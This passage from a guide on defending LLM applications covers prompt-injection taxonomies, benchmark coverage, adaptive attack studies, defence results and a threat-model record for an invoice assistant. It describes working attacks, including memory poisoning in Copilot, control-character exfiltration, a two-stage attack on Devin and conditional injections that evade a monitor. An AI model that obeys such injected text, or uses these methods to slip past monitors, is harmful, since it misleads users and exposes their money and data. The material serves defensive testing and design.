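Some values are more dangerous together, such as changing only the content and preserving the task. Suppose a supplier's email makes the invoice assistant add a false phone number for payment queries to a reply it was already going to send. The assistant still calls the expected tool and answers the supplier's question, so neither a check on its actions nor a check on the finished task detects the attack.

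Assigning the values takes judgement. Chang and colleagues automated much of it with simple rules and LLM judges, and compared the results with human labels on 1,049 cases. The judges had particular trouble with topic relation. In one case, the user asked an agent to pay a bill, and the injection asked for a different transfer that would reveal one of the user's subscriptions. The human label was off-topic, but GPT-5.6-Luna called the attack on-topic because both requests involved a payment. A team needs to decide how to label such borderline cases for its own application before it starts counting.

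The taxonomy also leaves out the user's own instructions, which it treats as the task. It therefore has no clear place for text that the clerk pastes into a request, so a team has to cover that text separately.

### What a system's design rules out

Nine dimensions with two values each give $2^9 = 512$ combinations, but no application faces all of them. Three facts about an application can rule out a value: which sources it trusts, whether it can receive text that the user doesn't see, and whether it keeps anything for later tasks.

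If the invoice assistant had no memory, no attack could change its stored state, and 256 combinations would remain. Testers could start a fresh session for each case and check only what the assistant did there. With memory, they also have to check what it saved and then run later tasks, because a planted note may do nothing until the clerk next asks about the supplier.

Removing the memory would not rule out conditional attacks, because text in an email could still take effect only when the clerk requests a payment later in the same session. It would not rule out all lasting damage either. If a later version of the assistant could edit supplier records, a false entry there would persist, but it would not count as agent state modification because the taxonomy includes only changes to the agent's own state.

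The other two facts don't help this team much. PDFs and formatted emails can carry hidden text. The assistant also trusts the supplier records that staff maintain, so an attacker with a stolen staff password could use a trusted source. The remaining six dimensions all depend on what the attacker writes, and three also depend on what the user has asked for. The team can leave some of those values out of a test, but it should list them as untested.

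### Three documented attacks

Chang and colleagues applied the taxonomy to six attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products. Three of the attacks show how an attacker can get past a reasonable-looking check.

The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot began with an apparently ordinary document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised it correctly, so a tester who checked only the summary would have passed the system. Copilot then asked whether the summary had been helpful. Either answer triggered the attack, which made Copilot store a malicious instruction that affected later conversations.

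In an attack on a command-line application, one cell of a spreadsheet contained the injection. When the user asked about a particular customer, the model took data from other rows and wrote it into its answer as control characters. macOS Terminal interpreted those characters and sent the data out in a network request. The model never called a tool, so a monitor that checked only tool calls would not have stopped the attack.

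The attack on Devin, a coding agent, used two web pages. Text on the first page made Devin start a local server that exposed its files, then visit the second page. The second page made Devin open the server to the internet and reveal its address. Developers often start local servers, so a filter that read only the first page could easily have let it through.

### Sorting attacks by how the text is built

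PIAtlas, a taxonomy by Damianakis and Psounis, instead classifies attacks by how the injected text is built. Each of its six classes covers one thing an attacker can manipulate: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily an inspector can read it, the reason given for complying, the situation or role the text sets up for the model, and the form of the response. By design, the taxonomy does not classify attacks by how the text arrives, what the attacker wants or how the attacker found the wording.

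The two taxonomies therefore group attacks differently. PIAtlas puts two attacks in one class if they make the same false claim of authority, even if one is an email seeking bank details and the other is a web page that plants a note in memory. Damianakis and Psounis regard memory poisoning as a new channel for familiar constructions, whereas Chang and colleagues classify it separately because it requires an additional defence.

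Which view is more useful depends on the defence. A filter or a trained model reacts to wording, so its testers need a wide range of constructions. A monitor that checks a recipient against an approved list doesn't process the injection's text, so its testers need to vary what the attack tries to do.

PIAtlas also helps testers choose which kinds of attack to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{250}$ possible texts of 50 tokens, too many to sample usefully. Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and classified thousands of them. Most attacks combined several techniques, but the techniques came from only a few of the six classes. People who adapted their attacks in LLMail-Inject, a public competition to attack an email assistant, favoured classes that common benchmarks under-represent. The collection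 contains fewer successful attacks than its size suggests, because only about 2% of the distinct submissions from two competitions had achieved their goal.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Chang and colleagues also used their taxonomy to examine nine benchmarks, the standard sets of cases researchers use to compare defences. Most of the benchmarks concentrate on attacks with a single visible payload in plain language, no condition and no effect on memory. Hidden, conditional, multi-payload and memory attacks appear mainly in benchmarks built to study them.

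Even when the nine benchmarks together include two values, they may never include both in the same attack. To measure this, Chang and colleagues counted every pair of values from different dimensions:

$$\binom{9}{2} \times 2^2 = 36 \times 4 = 144.$$

Nineteen of these 144 pairs appear in none of the nine benchmarks. Fifteen of the 19 are among the 36 pairs in which both values require extra work from the attacker, such as hiding text, or extra capabilities in the system, such as stored memory. About 42% of those 36 pairs are therefore untested, compared with about 4% of the other 108.

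Measuring coverage by pairs of properties is also lenient. For example, text hidden in a PDF could plant a note for use when the clerk next asks about a supplier. That attack is hidden, conditional and state-modifying, but benchmarks could cover all three pairs of these properties without including an attack that has all three.

A benchmark with more attack samples doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of attack. LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 distinct attack samples, but they come from only four scenarios, which fix the attacker's goal and the intended effect. Stopping all of them would be good evidence that a defence handles variations in wording, but weak evidence that it stops attacks with other goals.

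### Forty cases, altered

To see whether these gaps matter, Chang and colleagues paired each of the 40 user tasks in the office section of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated work for agents, with a randomly chosen attack. They then had an LLM rewrite each case so that the attack was conditional, on-topic and aimed only at content. Without any added defence, an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna completed all 40 original tasks and resisted all 40 original attacks, so the original cases couldn't show whether a defence helped.

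The altered cases could. The table gives the results out of 40 for GPT-5.6-Luna and Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. The DeBERTa detector and PromptArmor are filters.

| Defence | Successful attacks, GPT-5.6-Luna | Successful attacks, Llama | Tasks completed, Llama |
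|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 (17.5%) | 10 (25%) | 14 (35%) |
| CaMeL | 1 (2.5%) | 1 (2.5%) | 10 (25%) |
| MELON | 8 (20%) | 8 (20%) | 14 (35%) |
| DeBERTa detector | 3 (7.5%) | 5 (12.5%) | 9 (22.5%) |
| PromptArmor | 3 (7.5%) | 2 (5%) | 14 (35%) |

MELON's poor result makes sense given the conditional attacks. If an injection acts only when the user asks about a certain subject, it stays inactive in MELON's second run, so MELON finds no suspicious match between the two runs.

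With GPT-5.6-Luna, the agent completed 36 of the 40 altered tasks under PromptArmor, 16 under the DeBERTa detector and 11 under CaMeL. PromptArmor and the DeBERTa detector let through the same number of attacks, but a company would find PromptArmor far more usable. CaMeL's low completion rate may also have contributed to its security, since an agent that abandons most of its tasks has fewer chances to do harm. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported a much smaller drop in completion with o3, an OpenAI model from 2025: the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, against 84% without the defence.

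CaMeL's 2.5% is one successful attack in 40, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 13%. Three attacks got past the filters, which gives an interval of about 2% to 20%. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that CaMeL stops more of these attacks than the filters do, although CaMeL's design gives some reason to expect it.

It also doesn't show which of the three properties made the altered attacks work. The rewriting could also change the user's task and the attacker's goal, and some of the new goals may have been easier to reach. Chang and colleagues chose GPT-5.6-Luna partly because it did so well on the original cases, which made the contrast larger. Still, a team that relied on the original 40 cases would have reported perfect security for a system that fails on fairly small variations.

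### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed list of attacks, usually written before the defence existed. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and changes the attack in response to the results. Static tests take little effort to run and repeat, so they are useful for noticing when an update has made a system worse. However, they only measure resistance to the listed attacks, and real attackers will try others.

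Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how large the difference can be in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They took 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with a method suited to it. The automated methods repeatedly generated candidate attacks, scored them against the defended system, and used the best to produce new ones. More than 500 people also took part in a red-teaming competition.

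Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences rely on prompts. One marks certain text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. They had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's static attacks, but now let through more than 95% of attacks. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard.

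Attacks from an automated search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the search used no information about the defence. When the attacker knew the design, the search soon found text telling any system that was only summarising to ignore the attack, and the success rate rose to 95%. This is another example of the conditional property, which the search found a year before Chang and colleagues included it in their taxonomy.

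Automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while human participants succeeded in 100%. The human figure includes every scenario that at least one person beat, though many individual attempts failed.

These rates don't rank the defences against one another, because the researchers followed each defence's original test procedure where they could. They deliberately gave the attacker large computing resources, since they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. Their search against the filters also used each filter's confidence score. A supplier emailing the invoice assistant would see only the replies, and would probably need many more attempts. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence, because filters stop unsophisticated attacks.

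None of the 12 defences in the study was a monitor that enforces rules on tool calls, so the results can't show whether CaMeL, FIDES or Progent would fail in the same way.

### Progent under an adapted attack

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of rules, with an attack adapted to it. The attack presented the harmful action as routine and already authorised, and it targeted Progent's weakest part, the LLM that proposes changes to the rules. The team ran an agent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and used the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo sections with all of the injections for that section.

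| AgentDojo section | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adapted attack, but this test was much less demanding than the one Nasr and colleagues ran. The attacker used a single handwritten template and did not search for a better one. The adapted attack succeeded less often than the original, which suggests that the attack itself was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think the mild wording meant to persuade Progent's model also made the agent less likely to obey.

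No attack on office work succeeded even without a defence, so that section can't show whether Progent stops attacks. Excluding office work, the averages are roughly 39%, 6% and 4%. The researchers repeated the whole study three times and got very similar numbers, but they used the same cases and turned down the model's randomness, so the repeats show that the result is stable without broadening the sample.

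In this setting, Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent made about 15 times as many LLM calls per task. Progent's developers had reported similarly low success rates for adapted attacks, between about 0.5% and 4.2%, using a stronger model. Narisetty and colleagues' company builds tools of this kind and so has an interest in the result, though they acknowledge that one test can establish little.

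The experiment they propose next matters most for the invoice assistant. It tests whether an attacker can do harm using only the actions that the rules already allow, for example by rewriting the text of a permitted email.

### What a low rate can prove

A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If each of $n$ independent cases has the same chance $p$ of success, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%. For 40 cases,

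$$(1-p)^{40} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 0.072.$$

A defence that stops all 40 test cases could still have a true attack success rate of about 7%. To claim a rate below 1%, a team would need 299 cases without a successful attack. Both figures assume that the cases are independent, and forty rewordings of one attack are closer to one case than to forty. The figures also apply only to attacks like those in the test.

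Repetition raises the rate again. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the reported rate was 4.7% for one attempt. The formula gives 38% after ten attempts, compared with a reported 33.6%, and 99% after a hundred, compared with a reported 63.0%.

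The attempts were evidently not independent in this sense, probably because some cases were easy to attack and others very hard. Attackers beat the easy ones early and spent further attempts on the hard ones. Whenever success rates differ between cases, applying the formula to the average rate gives too high an answer. An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect. A team can't safely calculate the result of a hundred attempts from the result of one, so it has to test with as many attempts as its attackers can realistically make.

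Sources disagree about which test produced the Opus 4.5 figures. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks. VentureBeat, like Narisetty and colleagues, attributes them to adaptive attacks on coding agents. It also gives 0% for the same model when it operated a computer with extended thinking. Anthropic's system card, its published report on the model's testing, lists the benchmark and the adaptive coding tests separately. Quoting "4.7%" without naming the test therefore omits most of what the number means.

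### The newest models

Results still vary with the setting. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against a coding agent, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. Its headline figure for the browser agent is 31% before safeguards. For Opus 5, from July 2026, The Decoder reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's general test. By the calculation above, zero in 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% in such scenarios.

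Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation. Opus 5's attack success rates are therefore a rough upper limit for Opus 5.5 on those tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 has also improved.

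According to the same system card, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. This is probably the weakness described in Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), which reports that resistance improved for web pages and tools but got worse for text that staff paste in. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* also lists pasted text among the differences from Opus 5 that developers should handle. If the invoice assistant's team upgraded because of the better overall results, the assistant could become safer against suppliers' emails but less safe when the clerk pastes in text from a supplier's website.

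A result therefore applies to only one version of a model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and a team that switches to it needs to rerun its tests. The published rates also come from tests of browsers, coding tools and general agents. They can help the team choose a model, but none comes from testing an assistant that reads invoices, and a supplier can send more than 15 emails.

### A claim that others can check

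A modest result can be more informative than an impressive one if the test is well described. Maiorano (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, tested filters for a programming tutor. The attacker was a student who wanted complete solutions and could not see the system's internals. The study excluded injections in documents. It used 369 attacks and 111 legitimate questions, all synthetic.

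| Filter | Attacks missed | Legitimate questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Maiorano's own filter | 46.34% | 0.00% |
| Prompt Guard | 38.48% | 3.60% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0.00% | 16.22% |

A claim about a filter should always include its false alarms. Maiorano's filter misses nearly half the attacks, but a school can tell from its figures what to expect. NeMo Guardrails missed no attacks but blocked 18 of the 111 legitimate questions, and it took about 1.5 seconds per query, against 2.5 milliseconds for Maiorano's filter. If it blocked genuine emails at the same rate, an accounts department that receives 200 a day would have about 32 held up, and the clerk would soon start releasing them without looking.

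Testers also have to check the scoring. Nasr and colleagues warn that LLM judges can be fooled, like the models they assess, and so verified their successful attacks by hand. Ordinary code is even better when the outcome is definite, such as an amount of money.

For the invoice assistant, the approval of outgoing emails doesn't stop a supplier's text from inflating a payment proposal. Suppose the team adds a filter on incoming email and tests it against that attack. With invented figures, its claim might read:

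> The team tested whether text in a supplier's email or PDF could make the invoice assistant propose paying more than the invoice total. The assistant ran on version 3.2 of the provider's model, with the incoming-email filter on. Each attack came from an untrusted source, used a single payload in plain English, and tried to change only the amount. Some attacks were hidden and some visible, and some were meant to take effect only under certain conditions. The attacker knew the system prompt and the filter's design, saw the assistant's replies but not the filter's scores, and could revise each attack up to 20 times. In 6 of 300 cases (2.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 4.3%), at least one attempt led the assistant to show the clerk an inflated amount. Code compared the amounts, and a person checked every success. The filter also held 9 of 300 genuine emails. The test did not cover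 attacks split across several messages, encoded text, other languages, notes in memory, text pasted by the clerk, messages from stolen staff accounts, attackers who make more than 20 attempts, or any other version of the model or filter.

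## A short process and the record it produces

A tested claim, such as the one about inflated payments, is useful only if people can find it, see what it depends on and notice when a software change makes it out of date. The threat-model record keeps this information in one place, but only if the team is willing to write and revisit it. Shostack (2007) observed in *The Trouble with Threat Modeling* that people on Microsoft's product teams spent time on a process if it was easy or rewarding, and otherwise did as little of it as they could get away with.

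A lightweight process takes one session of an hour or two and produces a record of one or two pages, containing only fields that someone reads. Published practice suggests this session length is realistic. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends reserving at least two hours, the first of which is usually spent agreeing on how the system works. Mozilla's *Rapid Risk Assessment* mainly covers how much harm a failure would do. It takes 30 to 60 minutes, and Mozilla considers a longer first meeting a failure. Shostack, in *Why PHANTOM-B?*, claims that a team can apply the eight prompts to any LLM deployment in under an hour.

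Short sessions can find flaws. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) describes a law enforcement organisation that already knew of a flaw in its system and wanted to see whether a session would uncover it. The session uncovered that flaw in 20 minutes and then three more. This anecdote comes from someone who ran such sessions for customers, and it doesn't show how many flaws the session missed.

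### How Microsoft shortened its process

Microsoft's threat-modeling process had 17 steps when Shostack joined the company, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *How could LLMs change threat modeling*. The first step was to list all of the team's assumptions, and nobody ever used the list. Shostack cut the process to five steps and later to four.

*Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) reports fewer steps, with 9 in the method from one of the company's books and as many as 11 in other methods. Shostack (2008) mentioned in a conference talk that Microsoft had developed more than one process per year, so the 17 steps may belong to an internal version. The five-step version in Softpedia's *The 5 Steps to Microsoft Threat Modeling Process* began with "vision", in which the team considered its security requirements and how people would use the software. The four-step version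 consisted of drawing a diagram, listing threats, choosing mitigations and validating the result.

Besides being long, the process included steps that were there only because somebody felt a threat model ought to have them. DREAD, a scheme for scoring risks, used undefined scales, so its numbers made guesswork look like calculation. Teams also didn't know what to do with the threats they found, which weren't quite bugs, and left them unresolved. Few people asked to see a threat model, so teams had little reason to keep one up to date. Shostack found that it helped to treat threats as bugs and countermeasures as features, because developers already know how to handle both. The German developers whom Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues surveyed asked for something similar, a connection to their ticket system.

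When a reviewer asked for evidence that Microsoft's choices were the right ones, Shostack replied that they were useful and claimed nothing more.

### Which assumptions to write down

The story of the unused list is troubling for anyone defending against prompt injection, because claims about such defences depend heavily on the team's assumptions. For example, the invoice assistant's approval rule for email protects nothing if the assistant can also send mail by a route the monitor doesn't control.

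The timing of Microsoft's list probably caused the problem. A team that lists its assumptions at the start of a session hasn't made any claims yet, so it can't tell which assumptions matter or when to stop. Shostack (2017) considers assumptions a difficult starting point but notes that people keep saying "I assume" while they look for threats. Shostack recommends writing those assumptions down and checking them afterwards.

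Even assumptions that people write down as they go can be little use. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of a service that produces documents such as invoices and payslips. The 91 students in the study wrote nearly as many assumptions as threats (602 and 630). About 70% of the students' assumptions stated a condition, such as "passwords are encrypted", without explaining what it meant for any threat. The researchers couldn't work out why anybody had made some of the assumptions, including one that two components communicated through sockets.

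About 58% of the students' assumptions, and 74% of those from five experts, excluded a threat from the analysis. This saves time, but if an assumption is wrong, a real threat is missing from the list.

The team can resolve the conflict by recording an assumption only if its failure would void a claim, and by giving each recorded assumption an owner and a check. This rule keeps "Only staff can edit supplier records", because the team wants to claim that payments go to the account on record, and drops the assumption about sockets. If an assumption is the only reason for leaving out a threat, the team should list the threat as an accepted risk so that readers can see it.

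The rule is a new, untested proposal, though it has precedents. Shostack's template for assumptions, as Van Landuyt and Joosen describe it, includes the impact if the assumption is wrong and who is following it up. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft for people who write web standards, recommends asking what threat would appear if an assumption failed. For example, if suppliers could edit their own records, a criminal with a supplier's password could change the account number, and code that compares a proposal with the record would find no mismatch.

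### The seven steps

Four people attend the invoice assistant's session: the lead developer, a second developer who will write most of the tests, the clerk and the finance manager. Mozilla advises against more than five people. Shostack's *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process* reports that sessions at Microsoft worked better with a security expert in the room, but a small company may not have one. The clerk's presence also matters because no one else knows how carefully people read the screen on a busy Friday.

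| Step | Who does most of it | Input | Output | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | Everyone | A short description of the assistant | What the record covers, and its owner | 10 |
| Draw the data flows and label the sources | Developers, with corrections from the clerk | An existing diagram or table | Data flows, trust boundaries and a trust label for each source | 25 |
| Ask what can go wrong | Everyone | The data flows and the assets | Six to eight threats, each with a path | 35 |
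| Choose a response | Everyone | The threats | Remove, restrict, check or accept, with an owner for each threat | 20 |
| Write a test for each threat | Developers | The threats and responses | What to try, and what must happen | 15 |
| Sign off the residual risk | Finance manager | What each response leaves uncovered | A signature, or a request for more work | 10 |
| Name the events that reopen the record | Developers | The current tools, data sources, memory, permissions and model | A list of events | 5 |

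Mozilla identifies the owner by asking who would decide to turn the service off during an incident. The invoice assistant's owner is therefore the finance manager, even though the lead developer knows far more about the assistant.

The team can find threats with the aids it already uses, such as STRIDE and PHANTOM-B, but it should write each threat as a path from a source of text to a harm. AWS uses a sentence template for this, with slots for the attacker, what they need, what they can do, the impact and the assets affected. People tend to start discussing fixes at this point, and Mozilla's guide advises whoever runs the meeting to refocus it when such a discussion lasts more than a minute.

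The four responses adapt the list in MDN, with "reduce" split in two because its two forms fail differently. A restriction in code works even when nobody is paying attention, whereas a check works only if a person or a filter notices the problem. Transfer is missing because another party's promise to handle a threat is an assumption, which needs an owner and a check like any other assumption. The order also matters. Shostack lists redesign first, then standard mitigations, then unusual ones, and acceptance last.

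Each test consists of an action to try and the result that must follow. For an accepted risk, the test checks whether the reason for accepting it still holds.

Two people need to sign off. Microsoft required individuals to confirm that a threat model had the right trust boundaries and matched what the team was building. The lead developer can confirm both, but a developer shouldn't accept a risk to the company's money, so the finance manager signs for the residual risk.

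Most of the process, including the diagram, the length of the session, the tests and tracking threats as ordinary work, comes from published practice. The trust labels come from research on prompt-injection defences. The rule about assumptions, the split between restricting and checking, the two signatures, the minutes allotted to each step and some of the reopening events are new proposals, and nobody has tested the combination.

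### The template

Every field in the template has a reader. If a team can't name one for a field, it should delete the field.

| Field | Contents | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Name, version, model version, date and owner | Anyone checking whether the record is current |
| Scope | What the record covers and leaves out | Reviewers |
| Data flows | A link to the diagram or table, with trust labels | Developers adding a feature |
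| Claims | What the defences achieve, with a link to the full conditions and test results | Whoever writes the security guide |
| Assumptions | The claim each one supports, its owner and its check | The owner of each assumption |
| Threats | Path, OWASP category, response, owner, test and residual risk | Developers and testers |
| Sign-off | Who confirmed the record's accuracy, who accepted the residual risk, and when | Auditors, and whoever takes over the system |
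| Reopening events | Changes that send the team back to the record | Anyone reviewing a code change |

The template has no field for likelihood. Mozilla discourages spending much time on likelihood because it is very hard to assess in most cases. A post on Shostack + Friends Blog complains about guidance that tells readers to estimate what an attacker will do, when they may know no more about this than the people who wrote the guidance. The same post cites regular review of a model's outputs as an example of a task that businesses do not fund. Listing such a task as the response to a threat is worse than openly accepting the risk, because readers will believe in a protection that nobody provides.

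The OWASP category is mainly for auditors and customers. The team gives each threat one label, with the year, or enters "None", and shouldn't spend long choosing.

### The completed record

The record below is for the invoice assistant, and its details are invented. The full conditions for the email and amount claims are in separate documents because each set would take up a page.

| Field | Entry |
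|---|---|
| System | Invoice assistant 1.4, on version 3.2 of the provider's model, 1 December 2026. Owner: finance manager |
| Scope | Incoming email, supplier lookup, replies, payment proposals, the clerk's review screen and memory. Excludes the payment system and the mail server |
| Data flows | The ten flows in the data flow table. Emails, attachments, pasted text, notes in memory and the model's output are untrusted |
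| Email claim | No email leaves the assistant unless the clerk has approved its exact recipient, text and attachments |
| Payment claim | No payment goes out unless the clerk has approved its exact payee, account and amount, and the account matches the supplier record |
| Amount claim | Text from a supplier inflated the proposed amount in 6 of 300 test cases |
| Data claim | The model provider keeps suppliers' data for no more than 30 days |
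| Sign-off | Accuracy: lead developer. Residual risk: finance manager |
| Reopening events | A new tool, data source, memory feature, permission or model version, a change in who approves what, or an incident |

The team kept four assumptions. If the clerk approves things without looking at them, the email and payment claims are still literally true but worthless, so the team treated them as void.

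| Assumption | Claim it supports | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the assistant's email passes through the monitor | Email | Second developer | At each release, try to send mail by another route. The mail server must refuse it |
| Only staff can edit supplier records | Payment | Finance manager | Review the list of people with edit rights every month |
| The clerk reads what they approve | Email and payment | Finance manager | Each month, add five altered items to the queue and count the approvals. Code stops these items from going out |
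| The provider deletes text after 30 days | Data | Finance manager | Check the contract and the account setting every quarter |

The record lists eight threats.

| Threat and path | OWASP category | Response | Owner | Test | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False payment: supplier's email or PDF → model → proposal | LLM01:2026 Prompt injection | Restrict: code takes the account from the supplier record. Check: a filter on incoming email, and the clerk's approval of the exact payment | Lead developer | Rerun the 300 cases. Then change approved proposals, and code must block every one | The clerk approves an inflated amount that the filter missed |
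| Wrong supplier: similar name on the supplier list → model → proposal | LLM07:2026 Misinformation | Restrict: code finds the supplier by purchase order number, not by name | Lead developer | Use suppliers whose names differ by one letter. Code must pick the right one every time | Staff enter the wrong supplier on the order |
| Ordinary fake invoice: criminal's email → assistant → clerk | None | Check: code holds any invoice without a matching order, and the clerk phones the supplier | Finance manager | Send ten fake invoices. Code must hold all ten | The criminal knows a real order number |
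| Leaked bank details: supplier's email → model → reply | LLM02:2026 Sensitive information disclosure | Check: the monitor sends only the exact email the clerk approved | Second developer | Send without approval, edit after approval, and reuse an approval. All three must fail | The clerk approves a harmful email |
| False note: supplier's email → memory → later session | LLM05:2026 Data and model poisoning | Restrict: memory holds three fixed fields. Check: the clerk confirms every change | Second developer | Plant a false address, start a new session and request a receipt. The draft must use the old address | The clerk confirms a false address |
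| Image link: supplier's email → model → review screen → outside server | LLM10:2026 Improper output handling | Remove: the screen shows plain text and loads nothing from outside | Lead developer | Display output that contains an image link. The screen must make no network request | The clerk copies a link into a browser |
| Overload: email with hundreds of attachments → model | LLM06:2026 Unbounded consumption | Restrict: 20 attachments per email, and a daily spending cap | Second developer | Send 300 attachments. Processing must stop at 20 | Genuine invoices wait until the next day |
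| Data at the provider: whole context → provider | LLM02:2026 Sensitive information disclosure | Accept: the company cannot run a good enough model itself | Finance manager | Confirm the deletion setting at each release | A breach at the provider exposes up to 30 days of email |

W3C warns that readers struggle with threats presented in large tables and recommends a short numbered index with the details elsewhere. A table with eight rows is manageable, but with twenty the team should probably follow that advice.

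The finance manager found the column of residual risks the most useful part. Four of the eight risks depend on the clerk noticing something, which nobody had realised while discussing the threats one at a time. If the monthly check shows that the clerk approves altered items, all four risks get worse.

### What the clerk approves

The team spent longest on what the clerk's approval of a payment should mean. In the simpler design, the clerk looks at an invoice and clicks "pay", then the assistant fills in the payee and the amount. The clerk has approved a payment, but the model still determines where the money goes after reading the supplier's text.

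W3C gives a similar example from web payments, in which a merchant shows a user a request for 10 USD and later claims that the user approved 100 USD. The approval was genuine, but nothing tied it to the amount. The team therefore chose exact approval, in which code saves the payee, account and amount when the clerk approves them, and only a payment with those values can go out. If anything changes, the approval lapses. Dongol's results on outgoing messages also support this choice.

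Exact approval of 200 payments a day, at 30 seconds each, would take the clerk 100 minutes. To reduce the work, code puts payments whose supplier and amount match a purchase order into one list, which the clerk approves as a whole. Each line in the list still has a fixed payee, account and amount. The clerk opens all other payments individually. The team decided against releasing small payments without approval because an attacker could learn the limit.

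Exact approval proves only what the clerk agreed to, and the amount could still be wrong. If the screen also shows the model's explanation for the amount, an injection can use it to persuade the clerk, for example by claiming that the supplier agreed to a surcharge by phone. The screen therefore shows the proposed amount beside the amount on the purchase order, and code supplies both.

### Whether to keep the memory

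The other difficult decision was whether the assistant needed a memory at all. Removing it would eliminate the false note and make testing simpler.

The clerk objected because the memory saves them from looking up where each supplier wants receipts sent. The team compromised by replacing free-text notes with three fixed fields: the address for receipts, the language of correspondence and the name of a contact. The assistant can propose a change to a field, but the clerk must confirm it and can see which email it came from.

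This restricts the memory, but removing it would have been safer. An attacker can no longer store long instructions but could still store a false address, which takes only a few words. The fields are now so similar to the supplier records that a stricter team would delete the memory and let staff enter the preferences in those records. The finance manager accepted the compromise for six months.

### Where to keep the record and when to reopen it

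MDN recommends keeping the threat model under version control with the code. A developer who adds a tool can then update the threat model in the same change, and a reviewer can see both updates. Version control also keeps old versions, so after an incident people can check what the team believed earlier. The finance manager doesn't use the code repository, so the team sends the manager a copy to sign. If the repository is public, unfixed threats belong in private tickets.

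Each response and test in the record also needs a work item in the ticket system. Microsoft considers threat modelling unfinished until the team has created work items for its findings.

Published lists of events that should reopen a threat model mostly cover changes to the system's structure. AWS mentions news about threats and features that significantly change data flows or affect security functions such as authentication. threatware's *Overview*, which documents a tool and template for threat modelling, says that a record needs updating only for new components, new types of data or new operational processes. Neither list includes a new model version, which matters for an LLM application because a new model can behave differently while the diagram stays the same. For example, a team that upgraded from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would need to look again at text the clerk pastes in.

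Some changes are easy to miss because they happen at the edge of the system. Shostack gives the example of a program that now receives its settings over a network, where an administrator used to type them in. The settings are the same, but many more people may be able to tamper with them. The equivalent for the invoice assistant would be letting suppliers edit their own records. The payment claim would then no longer hold, even if the assistant's code stayed the same.

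The team can automate some of the reminders. If the list of tools, the permissions and the model version are in configuration files, a simple script can reject any change to those files unless the developer also updates the record or states that it needs no update. The script can't detect when the provider changes the model behind an unchanged name, so the team should request a fixed version where the provider offers one. Reopening the record rarely requires a full session. The team reruns the tests for a new model version and, for a new tool, repeats the steps for the data flows it touches.

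### Drafting the record with a model

Teams will want a language model to write the record. *ThreatForest* (2026) tests a system from Amazon Web Services that does much of this work. It reads a code repository, generates threats, breaks each into attack steps, matches the steps to known techniques and suggests mitigations. Across seven sample applications, it produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. A panel of LLM raters scored the threats, attack steps and mitigations between 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, but judged only 29% of the matches to known techniques defensible. A single request to the same model more than doubled that percentage, so the low figure was mainly due to the separate component that did the matching. The developers say experts must review the output before anyone relies on it.

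Somebody therefore has to read 240 steps of middling quality for an application whose record should fit on two pages. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service* calls this a dangerous combination because the text is confident enough to persuade people, tedious enough to bore them, and hard to judge without skill they may not have. Shostack describes a student who thought a model's diagram was "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries, which the class had just discussed. Small changes in the wording of the request can also alter the result a great deal.

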